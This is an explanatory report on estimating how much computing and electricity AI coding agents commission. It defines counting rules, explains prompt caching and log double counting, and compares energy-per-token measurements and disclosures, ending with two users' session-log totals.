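# How much computing AI agents commission each day, and how to estimate it

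## What counts as computing commissioned by an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model produces an instruction, such as a command to open a file, and the software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next instruction. The loop continues until the model stops producing instructions or somebody stops the agent. Unlike a plain chatbot, which computes only when a person sends it a message, an agent can keep computing long after a single message. It may also start other agents, call services that run their own models, or launch a training job.

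All of this happens on chips that draw electricity, most of them in data centres. No company or public body publishes a daily total, so any estimate has to combine partial evidence from energy measurements, users' logs, traffic records and AI companies' own reports. The first step is to decide which computing to count. *Commissioned compute* is computing started by an AI system's own output rather than directly by a human message. This distinction can be hard to draw, as the example of a single request shows.

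### One request from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a ticket-sorting program keeps misfiling refund requests and to fix it. All the figures in this example are invented round numbers.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles such a message. The software combines the developer's sentence with standing instructions, a list of available tools, and notes on folders and permissions, then sends this prompt to the model. A token is the unit of text a model reads or writes, on average about three quarters of an English word. In a hypothetical example, the prompt is 20,000 tokens long, of which the developer wrote perhaps thirty, and the model returns 1,000 tokens that end in a request to open a file. One request to a model together with its response is a *model call*, and the developer started this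 one.

The model can't open the file itself. A *tool* is a function that the software makes available to the model, such as a command line or a web search, and a *tool call* is the model's structured request to run it. The software opens the file, adds its 4,000 tokens to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation, now 25,000 tokens long, back to the model. The model's output started the tool, and the tool's result started the second model call, without anyone typing anything.

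That second call requests a *skill*, which is a stored folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), an agent begins with only the name and description of each installed skill and loads the full text when a task seems to need it. Loading the skill here adds another 4,000 tokens to the conversation and leads to a third model call. The skill's text does no computing by itself, but its scripts can, on an ordinary processor. Anthropic's example is a script that extracts the fields of a PDF form without the script or the PDF passing through the model. The model's output triggered all this computing, though a person had installed the skill beforehand, perhaps as part of a *plugin*, an add-on package that can bundle skills, sub-agents and connections to outside tools.

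Next the agent launches a *sub-agent* to search the code. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a sub-agent in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has its own context (the text the model has in front of it), its own instructions and tools, and sometimes a different model. It returns only a summary. The main model decides when to delegate by comparing the task with each sub-agent's description, and a sub-agent with the right permission can launch its own sub-agents. The sub-agent in this example starts from 10,000 tokens and makes five model calls, for a total of 105,000 tokens. All five calls result from the main agent's output.

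The agent then queries an outside documentation service, which runs a language model to write its answers. Answering the query takes 10,000 tokens in another company's data centre. The agent's output started this computing too, but the developer's log will show the answer and not the tokens used.

Two steps later the agent issues a command that retrains the ticket sorter, and one Nvidia H100 chip runs for an hour. The agent started this job, but the job uses no language-model tokens. The agent then checks the training log, runs some tests and writes a note on the change. Its tenth model call produces a message to the developer, and the loop stops.

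| Part of the session | Model calls | Tokens | Immediate trigger | Counts that include it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent, first call | 1 | 21,000 | Developer's message | Broad |
| Main agent, later calls | 9 | 414,000 | Tool results | Middle, broad |
| Sub-agent | 5 | 105,000 | Main agent's tool call | Narrow, middle, broad |
| Outside service's model | 1 | 10,000 | Main agent's tool call | Narrow, middle, broad |
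| Training job | 0 | None (one H100-hour) | Main agent's command | Narrow, middle, broad |

The *narrow count* includes only the sub-agents, calls to other models, scheduled jobs and training runs that an AI system explicitly launches. The *middle count* adds every model call that follows a tool result rather than a human message. The *broad count* includes all computing in agent sessions, including calls that directly answer a human message.

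Excluding the training job, this session comes to 115,000 tokens under the narrow count, 529,000 under the middle count and 550,000 under the broad count. The middle count is more than four times the narrow one, and the broad count is only 4 percent larger than the middle one. The gap between the middle and broad counts depends on the session's length. If the session had stopped after two model calls, the middle count would have covered 55 percent of its tokens.

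### Autonomy by degrees

A human request starts this whole chain. The developer asked for a fix, and the agent chose to use a sub-agent. The developer could instead have requested the sub-agent by name, which Claude Code allows, and the chips would have done the same work. Or the developer might have set up a nightly check in March and forgotten about it. Whether the October run is autonomous depends on how specific the original instruction was, how long ago someone gave it, and whether anyone approved the steps in between.

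Some computing is requested by neither a person nor the model. When a conversation grows past a length set by a programmer, Codex automatically replaces it with a condensed version, which takes another request to OpenAI's servers. If this happens mid-task, it goes in the middle count by convention, since no human message came immediately before it. All three counts classify computing by its immediate trigger, not by how much freedom the agent had.

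The narrow count is closest to what people ordinarily mean by commissioning work, and a launch is a distinct event that one can look for in a log. But this count depends on how engineers arranged the software. For example, Claude Code has a setting that removes two built-in research sub-agents. Turning it on lowers the narrow count, but the main model then explores the files directly and does much the same reading.

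The middle count survives that rearrangement much better, and it has a commercial precedent. Under the rule in GitHub's *Copilot requests*, only the prompts a user sent to the coding assistant counted as premium requests, and the tool calls that Copilot made on its own did not. The session above would have been billed as one request, and 529,000 tokens would have been left off the bill. GitHub began moving to usage-based billing on 1 June 2026, and its *Usage-based billing for individuals* warns that a complex agent session uses significantly more than a quick chat question. The objection to the middle count is that inefficiency raises it. A model that needs twenty calls for a job is counted as commissioning far more than one that needs ten, even though it shows no more initiative. The count also includes the trivial case in which a chatbot runs one web search and then answers.

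The argument for the broad count is mostly practical. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) used records from OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests from many applications to many model providers. The records included the time, the model, the token counts and some context, such as whether a request invoked tool calling, but no text. Records like these can be used to pick out traffic that looks like an agent's, but they are much less suited to establishing whether a person or a tool produced the latest message. The drawback of the broad count is that it includes work a human plainly asked for, which matters little in long sessions but a good deal in short ones.

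### Why an agent rereads its context, and what caching changes

The nine later calls in the example took 414,000 tokens, although the tools returned only 36,000. This is because the model retains nothing between requests, as Anthropic explains in *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, so the software has to resend the instructions and all earlier messages and tool results each time.

If the conversation starts at *c* tokens and grows by *d* at each step, then *N* model calls take in

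*N* × *c* + *d* × *N*(*N* − 1)/2 tokens.

With *c* = 20,000 and *d* = 5,000, the total input is 425,000 for ten calls and 26.75 million for a hundred, so ten times as many calls use about 63 times as much input.

Providers avoid most of the repeated work by *prompt caching*. They store the results of processing the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when the next request begins with exactly the same text. There are therefore three kinds of token to distinguish. *Fresh input* is text the model processes for the first time, *cached input* is text whose stored results the provider reuses, and *output* is text the model generates. The main agent in the example processes 65,000 tokens of fresh input, 360,000 of cached input and 10,000 of output.

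Fresh input grows by only *d* per step, so Bolin can describe the computation needed to run the model as linear rather than quadratic when the cache works. This slightly understates the computation, because the model still has to read the stored results for every new token it generates, and this takes more work as the context lengthens.

The cache is also easy to lose. The match must be exact from the first token on, so switching models in mid-conversation forces the provider to process everything again. Cached text expires after five minutes or an hour without use, depending on the setting. An ordinary Claude Code sub-agent begins with different instructions, so its first call can't use the parent's cache, although a *fork* can use it because it is a copy that inherits the parent's full conversation. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context* reports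 that Codex sub-agents inherit most of the parent's history by default, and that one of the user's Codex threads had built up roughly 120 sub-agents. This is one person's reading of the settings. If the example's sub-agent inherited 30,000 tokens instead of its own 10,000, its total would rise from 105,000 to 205,000, and all of the increase would be cached input.

*Measuring tokens*, a guide to auditing agents from their local logs, divides a run more finely:

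total = *P* + *T* + *A* + *X* + *M*<sub>text</sub> + *M*<sub>tool</sub> + *R*

*P* is the user's prompt, *T* the tool results, *A* attachments such as start-up instructions, and *X* everything the software resends. The rest is output, which consists of ordinary text, tool calls, and reasoning *R*. Providers bill for reasoning even where they hide it. *X* is by far the largest part, according to the guide. In the example, it makes up 369,000 of the main agent's 435,000 tokens. Of these, 360,000 are cached, and the other 9,000 are tokens that the model wrote and then takes in as fresh input on the next call.

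### The same work in two logs

A sub-agent's summary appears twice in the example, once as the sub-agent's output and once as the main agent's input. Counting both is correct, because the chips generated the summary and then processed it as input. Double counting would mean adding the same piece of work twice because two records contain it.

Claude Code writes a separate log for each sub-agent, and *Inside the subagent trace file* shows that it has almost the same form as the parent's, with its own usage figures. The parent's totals may or may not already include the sub-agent's usage. Anthropic's *Track cost and usage*, which covers the company's kit for building agents, lists one field (`usage`) that leaves sub-agents out and two (`total_cost_usd` and `modelUsage`) that include them. In the example, the two agents together used 540,000 tokens. Adding the sub-agent's log to the inclusive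 total would give 645,000, which is 19 percent too high, while using the exclusive field alone would give 435,000, which is 19 percent too low.

Before version 2.1.277 of the kit, a resumed run started its totals from zero, so adding up the runs gave the right answer. Since that version, each run's totals include those of the session's earlier runs, so adding them up counts the earlier runs more than once. Parallel tool calls can also leave several messages in the log with the same ID and identical figures, and only one of these should count.

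Forks can inflate a total much more. A GitHub user, astarforbae, reported in *@ccusage/codex* that a program for totalling Codex usage treated each forked session as new, so it counted inherited tokens twice. If a parent session used 100 tokens and its fork ended at 150, the program reported 250 instead of 150. Removing repeated entries cut the user's own total from about 277 million tokens to 81 million, a 3.4-fold inflation. The correction merges any two entries with identical contents, so it might discard a few genuine ones, and heavy use of forks makes this an extreme case. Still, it is a good reason to distrust raw sums of session logs.

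Cursor, another coding tool, has had the opposite fault. In *In SDK , sub agent token calculation*, Manivannan asked why a run's usage figure left out sub-agents. The reply on Cursor's forum confirmed that the figure covers only the main conversation, though Cursor still meters and bills the rest.

A request that goes through a gateway can appear in the user's log, the gateway's traffic and the model provider's total. An estimate can use all three as checks on one another, but adding them would count the same request more than once.

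### Units

Tokens are the easiest unit to count, and most of the evidence is given in tokens. But a token takes far less computing in a small model than in a large one, a cached token takes far less than an output token, and training jobs and ordinary programs have no token counts.

Watt-hours put all computing on one physical scale. They don't measure the amount of work done, because a newer chip does more with the same electricity, and they leave out the energy used to make the hardware.

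Measuring usage in dollars at list price weights each kind of token roughly by what the provider charges for it. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gave the multipliers in 2025: writing text into the five-minute cache cost 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back cost a tenth. At Claude Sonnet 4's prices at the time, the example's main agent would cost about $0.50, compared with $1.43 without caching, and cached input would account for 83 percent of its tokens but 22 percent of its cost. Prices are a commercial decision, though, and may not track electricity use. Respan's vendor guide, *Claude prompt caching*, lists cache reads at a tenth of the input price on most Claude models but a fortieth on Fable 5.1, which isn't good evidence that the electricity differs by the same factor. Subscribers also don't pay list price per token, and the dollar figures in Claude Code's logs are estimates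 that the software computes from a built-in price table.

An H100-equivalent hour is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 for one hour. The unit suits training runs and whole data centres, and makes it possible to compare either with running models (*inference*). Because it measures capacity, a reserved chip counts in full even if it is half idle. The conversion from other chips also depends on the kind of work, because one chip may be stronger in arithmetic and another in memory.

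### The basic formula

For a day's energy the starting point is

daily energy = daily tokens × agent share × Σ (fraction of each token kind × energy per token of that kind) × data-centre overhead

with tool execution and training added separately. *Agent share* here is the part of all tokens that comes from agent sessions. The sum runs over fresh input, cached input and output. *Data-centre overhead* is the ratio of the whole building's electricity to that of the computing equipment, and it covers cooling and losses in power supply.

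This example uses invented energy values of 1 watt-hour per thousand output tokens, 0.1 per thousand fresh tokens and 0.01 per thousand cached tokens. The example session has 104,000 fresh tokens, 430,000 cached and 16,000 output across all its models, so it uses 10.4 + 4.3 + 16 = 30.7 watt-hours. If providers handle 1.1 trillion tokens a day, half of them from sessions like this one, and overhead multiplies energy use by 1.2, these sessions would use about 37 megawatt-hours a day, equivalent to a steady draw of 1.5 megawatts.

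An estimate can go badly wrong in the sum over token kinds. Treating all the input as fresh makes the estimate of the session's energy 2.3 times too high, and counting every token at the output rate makes it 18 times too high. The fractions of each kind must also come from agent traffic rather than AI traffic in general, because agents resend much more input.

The formula as written gives the broad count. The other two counts require selecting the tokens before applying the energy values, because the mix of tokens differs. The narrow count includes 21 percent of the example's tokens but 35 percent of its inference energy, because the sub-agent and the outside service reuse less from the cache.

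The training job can use far more energy than the rest of the session. If the H100 and its server use 1,000 watt-hours during the hour-long job, the session's total before overhead is 1,011 watt-hours on the narrow count and 1,031 on the broad one. Determining whether agents start such jobs often enough to matter in a daily total requires evidence beyond token counts.

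## Energy per token and per agent task

The formula at the end of the previous section requires an energy value for each kind of token, but no AI company has published one for a frontier model. Some researchers run open models on their own chips and read the energy counters. Others start from the few per-prompt figures that operators have released, or calculate similar figures from chip specifications. Others assume that energy use rises with price. The values below for a million tokens of fresh input range from less than 2 watt-hours to almost 1,800.

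Input and output tokens use different amounts of energy because a model handles a request in two phases. During *prefill*, the chip processes all the new input at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. During *decode*, it generates the output one token at a time. For each token, it must read the model's active weights from memory again, along with the stored results for all the earlier text (the *KV cache*). A chip serving a single conversation therefore spends a lot of energy moving weights to produce each token. Commercial servers process many conversations together (*batching*), so that one reading of the weights produces a token for each conversation.

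*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (Li, Gunawardena and Li, 2026) compared running one agent with running four at once on a small desktop machine. With four, the machine drew only 1.6 watts more, produced 2.6 times as many tokens, and used 60 percent less energy per output token. The saving has a limit, because each conversation has its own KV cache, which the chip has to read separately. Agents have long contexts, so the limit matters more for them than for chatbots.

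### What an energy figure covers

In August 2025 Google estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, including the AI chips, their host machines, idle capacity, and building overhead such as cooling. *Energy per Successful Goal* (Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.10 watt-hours for the active AI chips alone, which makes Google's total 2.4 times as large. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) gives a ratio of about 1.7, so the two papers probably define "active" differently.

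Including the rest of the server and the building roughly doubles an energy figure for GPUs alone. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) tested a machine with two Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, which drew 55 to 59 percent of its power. The processors, memory and other parts drew the rest. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) allows another 10 to 20 percent for the building.

Energy estimates also depend on whether they include idle power. The machine that Li and colleagues used drew about 36 watts while generating text and 15 while waiting. In one 80-minute run, that 15-watt baseline came to 73 of the 175 kilojoules used, or 42 percent. Subtracting it shows how much energy the agent added, but a total for all data centres has to include it, because machines draw that power whether or not an agent is busy.

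The formula's last step multiplies by data-centre overhead, so a GPU-only figure first needs to be scaled up to the whole server. Google's figure already includes that overhead, so multiplying it again would count the cooling twice.

### Measurements on open models

*Long Live the Librarian!* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured the three kinds of token separately in real agent runs. The software-engineering agents worked on tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. They ran on two open Qwen3.6 models, one with 27 billion parameters and one with 35 billion, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. One system was a single agent, and two others, BOAD and HyperAgent, divided the work among sub-agents.

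For each model call, the team read the energy counter built into the GPU, subtracted the idle power, and fitted the equation

*E* = *α* + *β*<sub>fresh</sub>*x*<sub>fresh</sub> + *β*<sub>cached</sub>*x*<sub>cached</sub> + *β*<sub>output</sub>*x*<sub>output</sub> + *ε*

*E* is the energy of the call, each *x* is a token count, each *β* is the energy that one more token of that kind adds, *α* is the fixed energy per call, and *ε* is the residual. The coefficients below are converted from millijoules per token to watt-hours per million tokens, and *R*² is the share of the variation in energy that the equation accounts for.

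| Model and chip | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B (3B active), A100 | 8.5 | 0.38 | 269 | 0.979 |
| 35B (3B active), B200 | 1.8 | 0.15 | 183 | 0.987 |
| 27B, B200 | 9.4 | 0.57 | 976 | 0.992 |

An output token uses 32 to 103 times as much energy as a fresh input token, and a cached input token uses 4 to 8 percent as much as a fresh one. The paper reports that output tokens use 30 to 1,000 times as much energy as input tokens, fresh or cached, but its own coefficients for the 27-billion-parameter model give a ratio of about 1,700 for cached tokens.

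Total token counts are therefore a poor guide to energy use. On the 27-billion-parameter model, HyperAgent used 34 watt-hours per task and the single agent used 16, even though HyperAgent processed fewer tokens (1.59 million, compared with 2.71 million). HyperAgent used more energy because it generated more output, 35,400 tokens compared with 15,400.

Cho and colleagues traced part of the extra output to repeated file lookups. A sub-agent starts each launch without the history of earlier launches, so it rereads files and repeats the relevant passages in its report. The team flagged every file read that overlapped an earlier one in the same task with no edit in between, and counted all the output on those turns. This gives an upper bound on the repeated output, since those turns may also contain new reasoning. The worst case was HyperAgent's test-running sub-agent. Its repeated reads within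 a single launch accounted for up to 34 percent of the system's output on file-reading turns, and its rereads of files from its own earlier launches accounted for up to 27 percent.

The team then built a search sub-agent that keeps its history for the whole task and returns file locations instead of copied passages. It cut GPU energy by 11 to 30 percent at about the same success rate. A token in the narrow count, which includes all sub-agent work, may take more energy than one in the middle count, because delegating work produces more output per token read.

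Removing all but the five most recent tool results from the context increased energy use in every setting. For HyperAgent on the 27-billion-parameter model, energy use rose by 11 percent even though output fell slightly. The paper attributes the increase to agents having to search again for the removed information. Reduced caching probably contributed too, since removing old results changes the text that the cache has to match.

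Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran Codex on engineering simulations, mostly with open models on local hardware. Over 693 runs, input made up 99.0 percent of the tokens, and 94.9 percent of that input came from the cache. The chip therefore computed only 6.0 percent of the tokens, and an energy estimate based on the total token count would be about 17 times too high. That factor assumes cache reads use no energy, so the true error would be somewhat smaller.

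These measurements come from small models under light load. They may understate the energy per token of a frontier model, which has more active parameters, but overstate that of a busy commercial server, which spreads its energy over many users. *Where Does the Energy Go?* reports 0.92 joules per output token for a machine handling 16 requests a second and 58.4 joules for one running a single coding agent, 63 times as much. Longer contexts and time spent on tools account for part of that gap. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper from the carbon-accounting firm Watershed, cites a finding by Oviedo and colleagues that laboratory benchmarks overstate the energy of production systems by 4 to 20 times.

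### Disclosures and estimates for chat prompts

Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt is the average for a single model. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) explains that Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranked the models by that average, and took the one that served the 50th-percentile prompt. Couch complains that Google gave no token counts with the figure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query but no method. Neither figure can be converted to energy per token without guessing the length of the prompt and the answer.

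Epoch AI's estimate is easier to check because its assumptions are public. Epoch AI assumes that GPT-4o has 100 billion active parameters and that a typical answer is 500 tokens long. Each token needs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so the answer takes about 10<sup>14</sup> operations. An H100 chip can perform almost 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, but Epoch AI assumes it achieves a tenth of that, so the answer takes about one second of chip time. Peak power is 1,500 watts per chip, including the server and the building. Epoch AI assumes average use of 70 percent of that, so the answer uses about 0.3 watt-hours.

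Long inputs greatly increase the energy a query uses. Epoch AI estimates that a query with 10,000 tokens of input uses about 2.5 watt-hours and one with 100,000 uses almost 40. Ten times the input takes about 16 times the energy because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Epoch AI calls its assumptions somewhat pessimistic and notes that later messages in the same conversation don't each require the energy for processing the long input again.

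Newer disclosures don't give energy per token either. Bistline writes in *An open framework for AI emissions measurement* that Meta publishes the GPU hours and emissions of each Llama release, and that Amazon Web Services shows its customers emissions by service. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather points out in Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (August 2026) that Anthropic has published no energy figure per prompt or per token. In September 2026 the sustainability news site Trellis reported on CLEER, a new method that estimates the energy of closed models from data on open ones. Its estimates depend on how closely the closed models resemble the open ones.

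Estimates of an agent's energy use can be wrong even when its code and models are public. *Promoting Sustainable Web Agents* (Krupp, Geißler et al., 2025) both measured and estimated the energy use of one such agent, MindAct, which browses the web. The estimate was seven times too high, even though it used energy per token from the paper's own measurements. The error probably came from assumptions about how much text the agent processes.

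### Prices as a stand-in for energy

Couch wanted to know the energy of his own Claude Code sessions, for which he had token counts but no power readings. He began with Epoch AI's 40 watt-hours for a query with 100,000 input tokens and about 530 output tokens. Anthropic charged five times as much for output as for input, so he assumed that an output token also used five times the energy. The energy of a fresh input token is then

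40 Wh ÷ (100,000 + 5 × 530) ≈ 0.00039 Wh,

or 390 watt-hours per million tokens. Output comes to 1,950. Anthropic's price multipliers for caching, 1.25 and a tenth, then give 490 for cache writes and 39 for cache reads.

Couch presents this as rough arithmetic and says of the cache figures, "I have no idea if these are reasonable guesses." He deliberately used Epoch AI's most energy-intensive case. The 10,000-token case would have given about 200 for fresh input and 990 for output.

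*AgentDecarbonizer* (Yan, Li and Liu, 2026) used the same method with OpenAI's prices, where output tokens cost six times as much as fresh input tokens and cached input tokens cost a tenth as much as fresh ones. It started from another team's estimate that a GPT-5 prompt with 10,000 input and 1,500 output tokens uses 33.8 watt-hours. This gives 1,780 watt-hours per million fresh input tokens, 10,670 per million output tokens and 178 per million cached input tokens, all roughly five times Couch's values.

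That difference comes mainly from the starting figure. Couch's coefficients for the 10,000-token case would put the same prompt at about 3.5 watt-hours, a tenth of what Yan and colleagues assumed. The price ratio has little effect. A ratio of 5 to 1 would raise the fresh-input value from 1,780 to about 1,930.

The single agent that Cho and colleagues measured can be used to test the energy coefficients, because both its token use and its energy use are known. Running on the 27-billion-parameter model, it used about 100,000 fresh tokens, 2.59 million cached tokens and 15,400 output tokens per task. The GPU used 16 watt-hours above idle, or about 32 after doubling to account for the server and the building. For the same tokens, Couch's coefficients give 170 watt-hours and Yan and colleagues' give 803.

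Model size could explain much of the gap between Couch's estimate and the measurements. If a frontier model has 100 billion active parameters, as Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4o, it might use almost four times as much energy per token as the measured model, though batching would reduce that figure. The difference in how energy is divided among token types is harder to explain. Couch's coefficients assign 59 percent of the task's energy to cache reads and 18 percent to output, while the measured coefficients assign about 8 percent to cache reads and 86 percent to output.

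On commercial servers, an output token probably takes between 5 and 100 times as much energy as a fresh input token. Batching saves energy mainly on output, so measurements on a lightly loaded chip overstate this ratio. Couch cites an analysis that puts it at about 15 for inputs of a few thousand tokens. The price-based guess is more accurate for cached input. It assumes a tenth of the fresh rate, slightly above the 4 to 8 percent that Cho and colleagues measured.

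### How much a cache read costs

Even a measured percentage for cache reads is an average over calls that use different amounts of energy per cached token. Most of the energy for cache reads goes to decode, so it is roughly proportional to context length multiplied by the number of output tokens. A cached token therefore accounts for about ten times as much energy in a call that generates 1,000 tokens as in one that generates 100.

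*The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for energy use from a language model's arithmetic and memory traffic. The formula was fitted to measurements of 13 open models on H100 chips, with an average error of 12 percent. By this formula, a typical agent request, with its much longer prompt, takes 13 times the energy of an ordinary one. Caching removes 93 percent of the prefill energy but not the energy used to read the cache during decode, so the agent request still takes 4.8 times as much energy as an ordinary one. Reading the KV cache accounts for 86 percent of the remaining energy.

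Energy estimates for closed models depend heavily on how much energy cache reads use, which is unknown. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), a project in which agents designed an ammonia plant, logged 565 million cache-read tokens over 63 sessions, compared with 14.7 million cache writes and 3.16 million output tokens. Its energy estimate is 6 kilowatt-hours if cache reads use no energy and 116 kilowatt-hours if they use as much as fresh input.

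A smaller example, of a million tokens, shows where the sensitivity comes from. Of these, 960,000 are cache reads, 36,000 are fresh input and 4,000 are output, which is close to the mix in Hausfather's logs of his own coding sessions. With Couch's coefficients, the fresh input uses 14.0 watt-hours and the output 7.8. If a cache read uses 10 percent as much energy per token as fresh input, the cached tokens add 37.4, bringing the total to 59 watt-hours. The table gives the total in watt-hours for three cache-read assumptions and three sets of coefficients.

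| Coefficients for fresh input and output | Cache reads at 1% | At 10% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues, 27B on B200 (GPU only) | 4.3 | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| Couch | 26 | 59 | 115 |
| Yan and colleagues | 124 | 278 | 534 |

Raising the cache-read percentage from 1 to 25 multiplies Couch's total by 4.5 but the measured total by only 1.5. When an output token uses 100 times as much energy as a fresh input token, output dominates the total and cache reads hardly matter. When it uses only five times as much, 960,000 cached tokens use more energy than 4,000 output tokens under most assumptions. Anyone making an estimate therefore has to choose the cache-read percentage and the output ratio together.

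Hausfather ran the same three percentages with Watershed's energy factors. For 3.2 billion tokens, he got about 70 kilowatt-hours at 1 percent, 170 at 10 percent and 330 at 25 percent. Going from 1 to 25 percent on roughly 3.07 billion cached tokens adds 260 kilowatt-hours, which implies that Watershed's value for fresh input is near 350 watt-hours per million tokens, close to Couch's 390. Hausfather's central estimate, the 10 percent case, averages 53 watt-hours per million tokens across all token types.

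Anthropic's data centre capacity is evidence against values much lower than Couch's. His coefficients imply 75.5 watt-hours per dollar of usage at list price, which would mean a steady draw of 85 megawatts at annual revenue of about $10 billion. Josh You of Epoch AI told Couch that Anthropic had more than 1,000 megawatts of capacity and that inference probably used more than 8 percent of it, or over 80 megawatts. The measured coefficients, doubled to cover the server and the building, would imply only about 15 megawatts. The comparison can't rule out higher values, because inference may use far more than 8 percent of capacity and subscribers may get more tokens per dollar than the list price implies.

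For agents on frontier models, a reasonable central estimate is about 60 watt-hours per million tokens, assuming about 96 percent of the tokens are cache reads. The uncertainty is a factor of five or six in either direction, from 10 to 300 watt-hours. If a cache read uses 10 percent as much energy as a fresh input token, the doubled measurements give about 10 watt-hours and the coefficients of Yan and colleagues give 278. The central estimate already includes the energy used by the server and the building. It would be much too low for traffic with little caching. With no caching, Couch's coefficients give almost 400 watt-hours per million tokens.

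### From tokens to finished tasks

Energy per token can fall even when a request takes more energy in total. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) points out that a longer answer raises the total but spreads the request's fixed energy use over more tokens. A figure per task avoids this problem, but tasks vary even more than tokens do. The single agent above used 16 watt-hours of GPU energy on a software bug. *Where Does the Energy Go?* reports about 830 watt-hours for one SWE-bench task, but that figure covers the whole machine, which was running only one agent.

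According to Hausfather, Watershed's white paper estimates that an agentic workflow of 5 to 50 model calls uses 50 to 500 watt-hours, or 10 watt-hours per call at either end. Watershed derived this range without measuring agents, by multiplying a figure for an ordinary chatbot by a factor from Hugging Face's AI Energy Score, a set of standard energy tests.

Ten watt-hours per call also looks high for agents that use caching. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues calculate that a cached agent request takes 4.8 times as much energy as an ordinary request. If an ordinary request takes 0.3 watt-hours, an agent call uses about 1.4 watt-hours and the same workflow uses 7 to 72. Couch's median session works out at 1.7 watt-hours per call. These two per-call figures aren't fully independent, since both rely on estimates for chatbots, but they suggest that 10 watt-hours is typical only of very large contexts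 or poor caching.

A further difficulty is that agents fail and try again. Panigrahy and colleagues propose counting energy per successful goal, where a goal is one user request together with the outcome it asks for. They add up the energy of every attempt at every goal and divide by the number of goals whose final answer passes a check:

energy per successful goal = total energy ÷ successful goals = energy per submitted goal ÷ success rate.

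In one run, an agent failed twice on a reasoning problem and solved it on the third attempt. The attempts used 160, 167 and 159 joules, a total of about 487 over 21 model calls. The average of 23 joules per call would not show the retries, and counting only the last attempt would leave out two thirds of the energy.

An agent can also finish a task but get it wrong. The model Granite 8B completed all 30 problems in a set of multi-step tool-use tasks but got none right, so its energy per successful goal is undefined. Across 11,621 goals with eight models, ranking by energy per successful goal instead of energy per submitted goal changed which model ranked first in 6 of 14 comparisons.

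The same team compared agents with a single model call on the same goals. The agent used more energy per success in 41 of 45 comparisons, up to 51 times as much. It used less in the other four, which all involved a calculation that the agent passed to a calculator and the single call usually got wrong. One response could in principle satisfy each of these goals, so the result doesn't extend to work such as fixing a large program, where a single call is unlikely to succeed.

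The success rate can affect the energy used per completed task more than any other factor. When Li and colleagues limited an agent to 115,000 output tokens, it succeeded in 1 of 48 attempts to build a power-converter model. Including the failed attempts, that one success took 8,357 kilojoules, or 2.3 kilowatt-hours. When they doubled the limit, the agent succeeded in 32 of 62 attempts, and the energy per success fell by a factor of at least eight.

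A daily total estimated from token records already includes failed attempts, so dividing it by the success rate would count them twice. An estimate that starts from the number of tasks completed correctly does need that division, or it will be too low.

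## Session logs from users of coding agents

Users of coding agents already have token records of this kind, including for failed attempts, because Claude Code and Codex log every session to the user's disk by default. Couch worked from Claude Code's logs, which give the time, model, request ID and four token counts for each model call: new input, text written to the cache, text read from the cache, and output. The logs also contain the user's messages, tool calls and tool results in order, so an analyst can see whether a person's message or a tool result came just before each call, as the middle count requires.

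### From log lines to totals

Adding up the token counts on every line of a Claude Code log overstates usage, because Claude Code logs each part of a response on its own line and repeats the full counts each time. Hausfather, writing on Skeptical Science, reports that this inflated his total by a factor of about 2.2. He corrected it by counting each message ID once, and Couch did the same with request IDs.

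Hausfather's disk also held two copies of every relevant file. Claude, which was helping him with the analysis, counted both, so its first estimate of his tokens was twice the right figure. He caught the mistake only because the numbers looked too high. The two errors multiply, so together they would have turned his 3.2 billion tokens into about 14 billion. Counting each ID once across all files, not just within each file, should remove both errors.

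The token fields also mean different things in different tools. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reconciles them for about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions from the daily work of 43 developers. Claude Code's input count excludes cached text, while Codex's includes it, so adding Codex's cached tokens to its input count counts them twice. About 96 percent of the input in these logs came from the cache, so this mistake would nearly double the result.

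Couch checked his reading of the logs by calculating the cost of his tokens for the previous month. He got $480.64, within a dollar of the figure from ccusage, a program that totals the same logs. The agreement suggests that he read the fields correctly, but it can't show whether the logs are complete, since both figures come from the same files.

### Two users' totals

Couch writes software and spends much of his workday running two or three coding agents at a time. Hausfather works for the payments company Stripe and used Claude Code for programming and data analysis, sometimes with many sub-agents. Couch gives figures for his median session, while Hausfather gives totals for the eight weeks from 31 May to 25 July 2026.

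| | Couch, median session | Hausfather, eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Typed prompts | 5 | 1,138 |
| Model calls | 24 | Just over 14,000 |
| Calls no typed prompt directly started | 19 (79%) | About 12,900 (92%) |
| Tokens | 592,439 | 3.2 billion |
| Tokens per call | About 25,000 | About 229,000 |
| Estimated energy | 41 Wh | 170 kWh (70 to 330) |
| Energy per million tokens | 69 Wh | 53 Wh |

About 96 percent of Hausfather's tokens were cache reads, and only 0.4 percent were output. His central estimate works out to about 150 watt-hours per typed prompt. Multiplying his 1,138 prompts by a published energy figure for a chatbot prompt would instead have given about 0.3 kilowatt-hours for all eight weeks.

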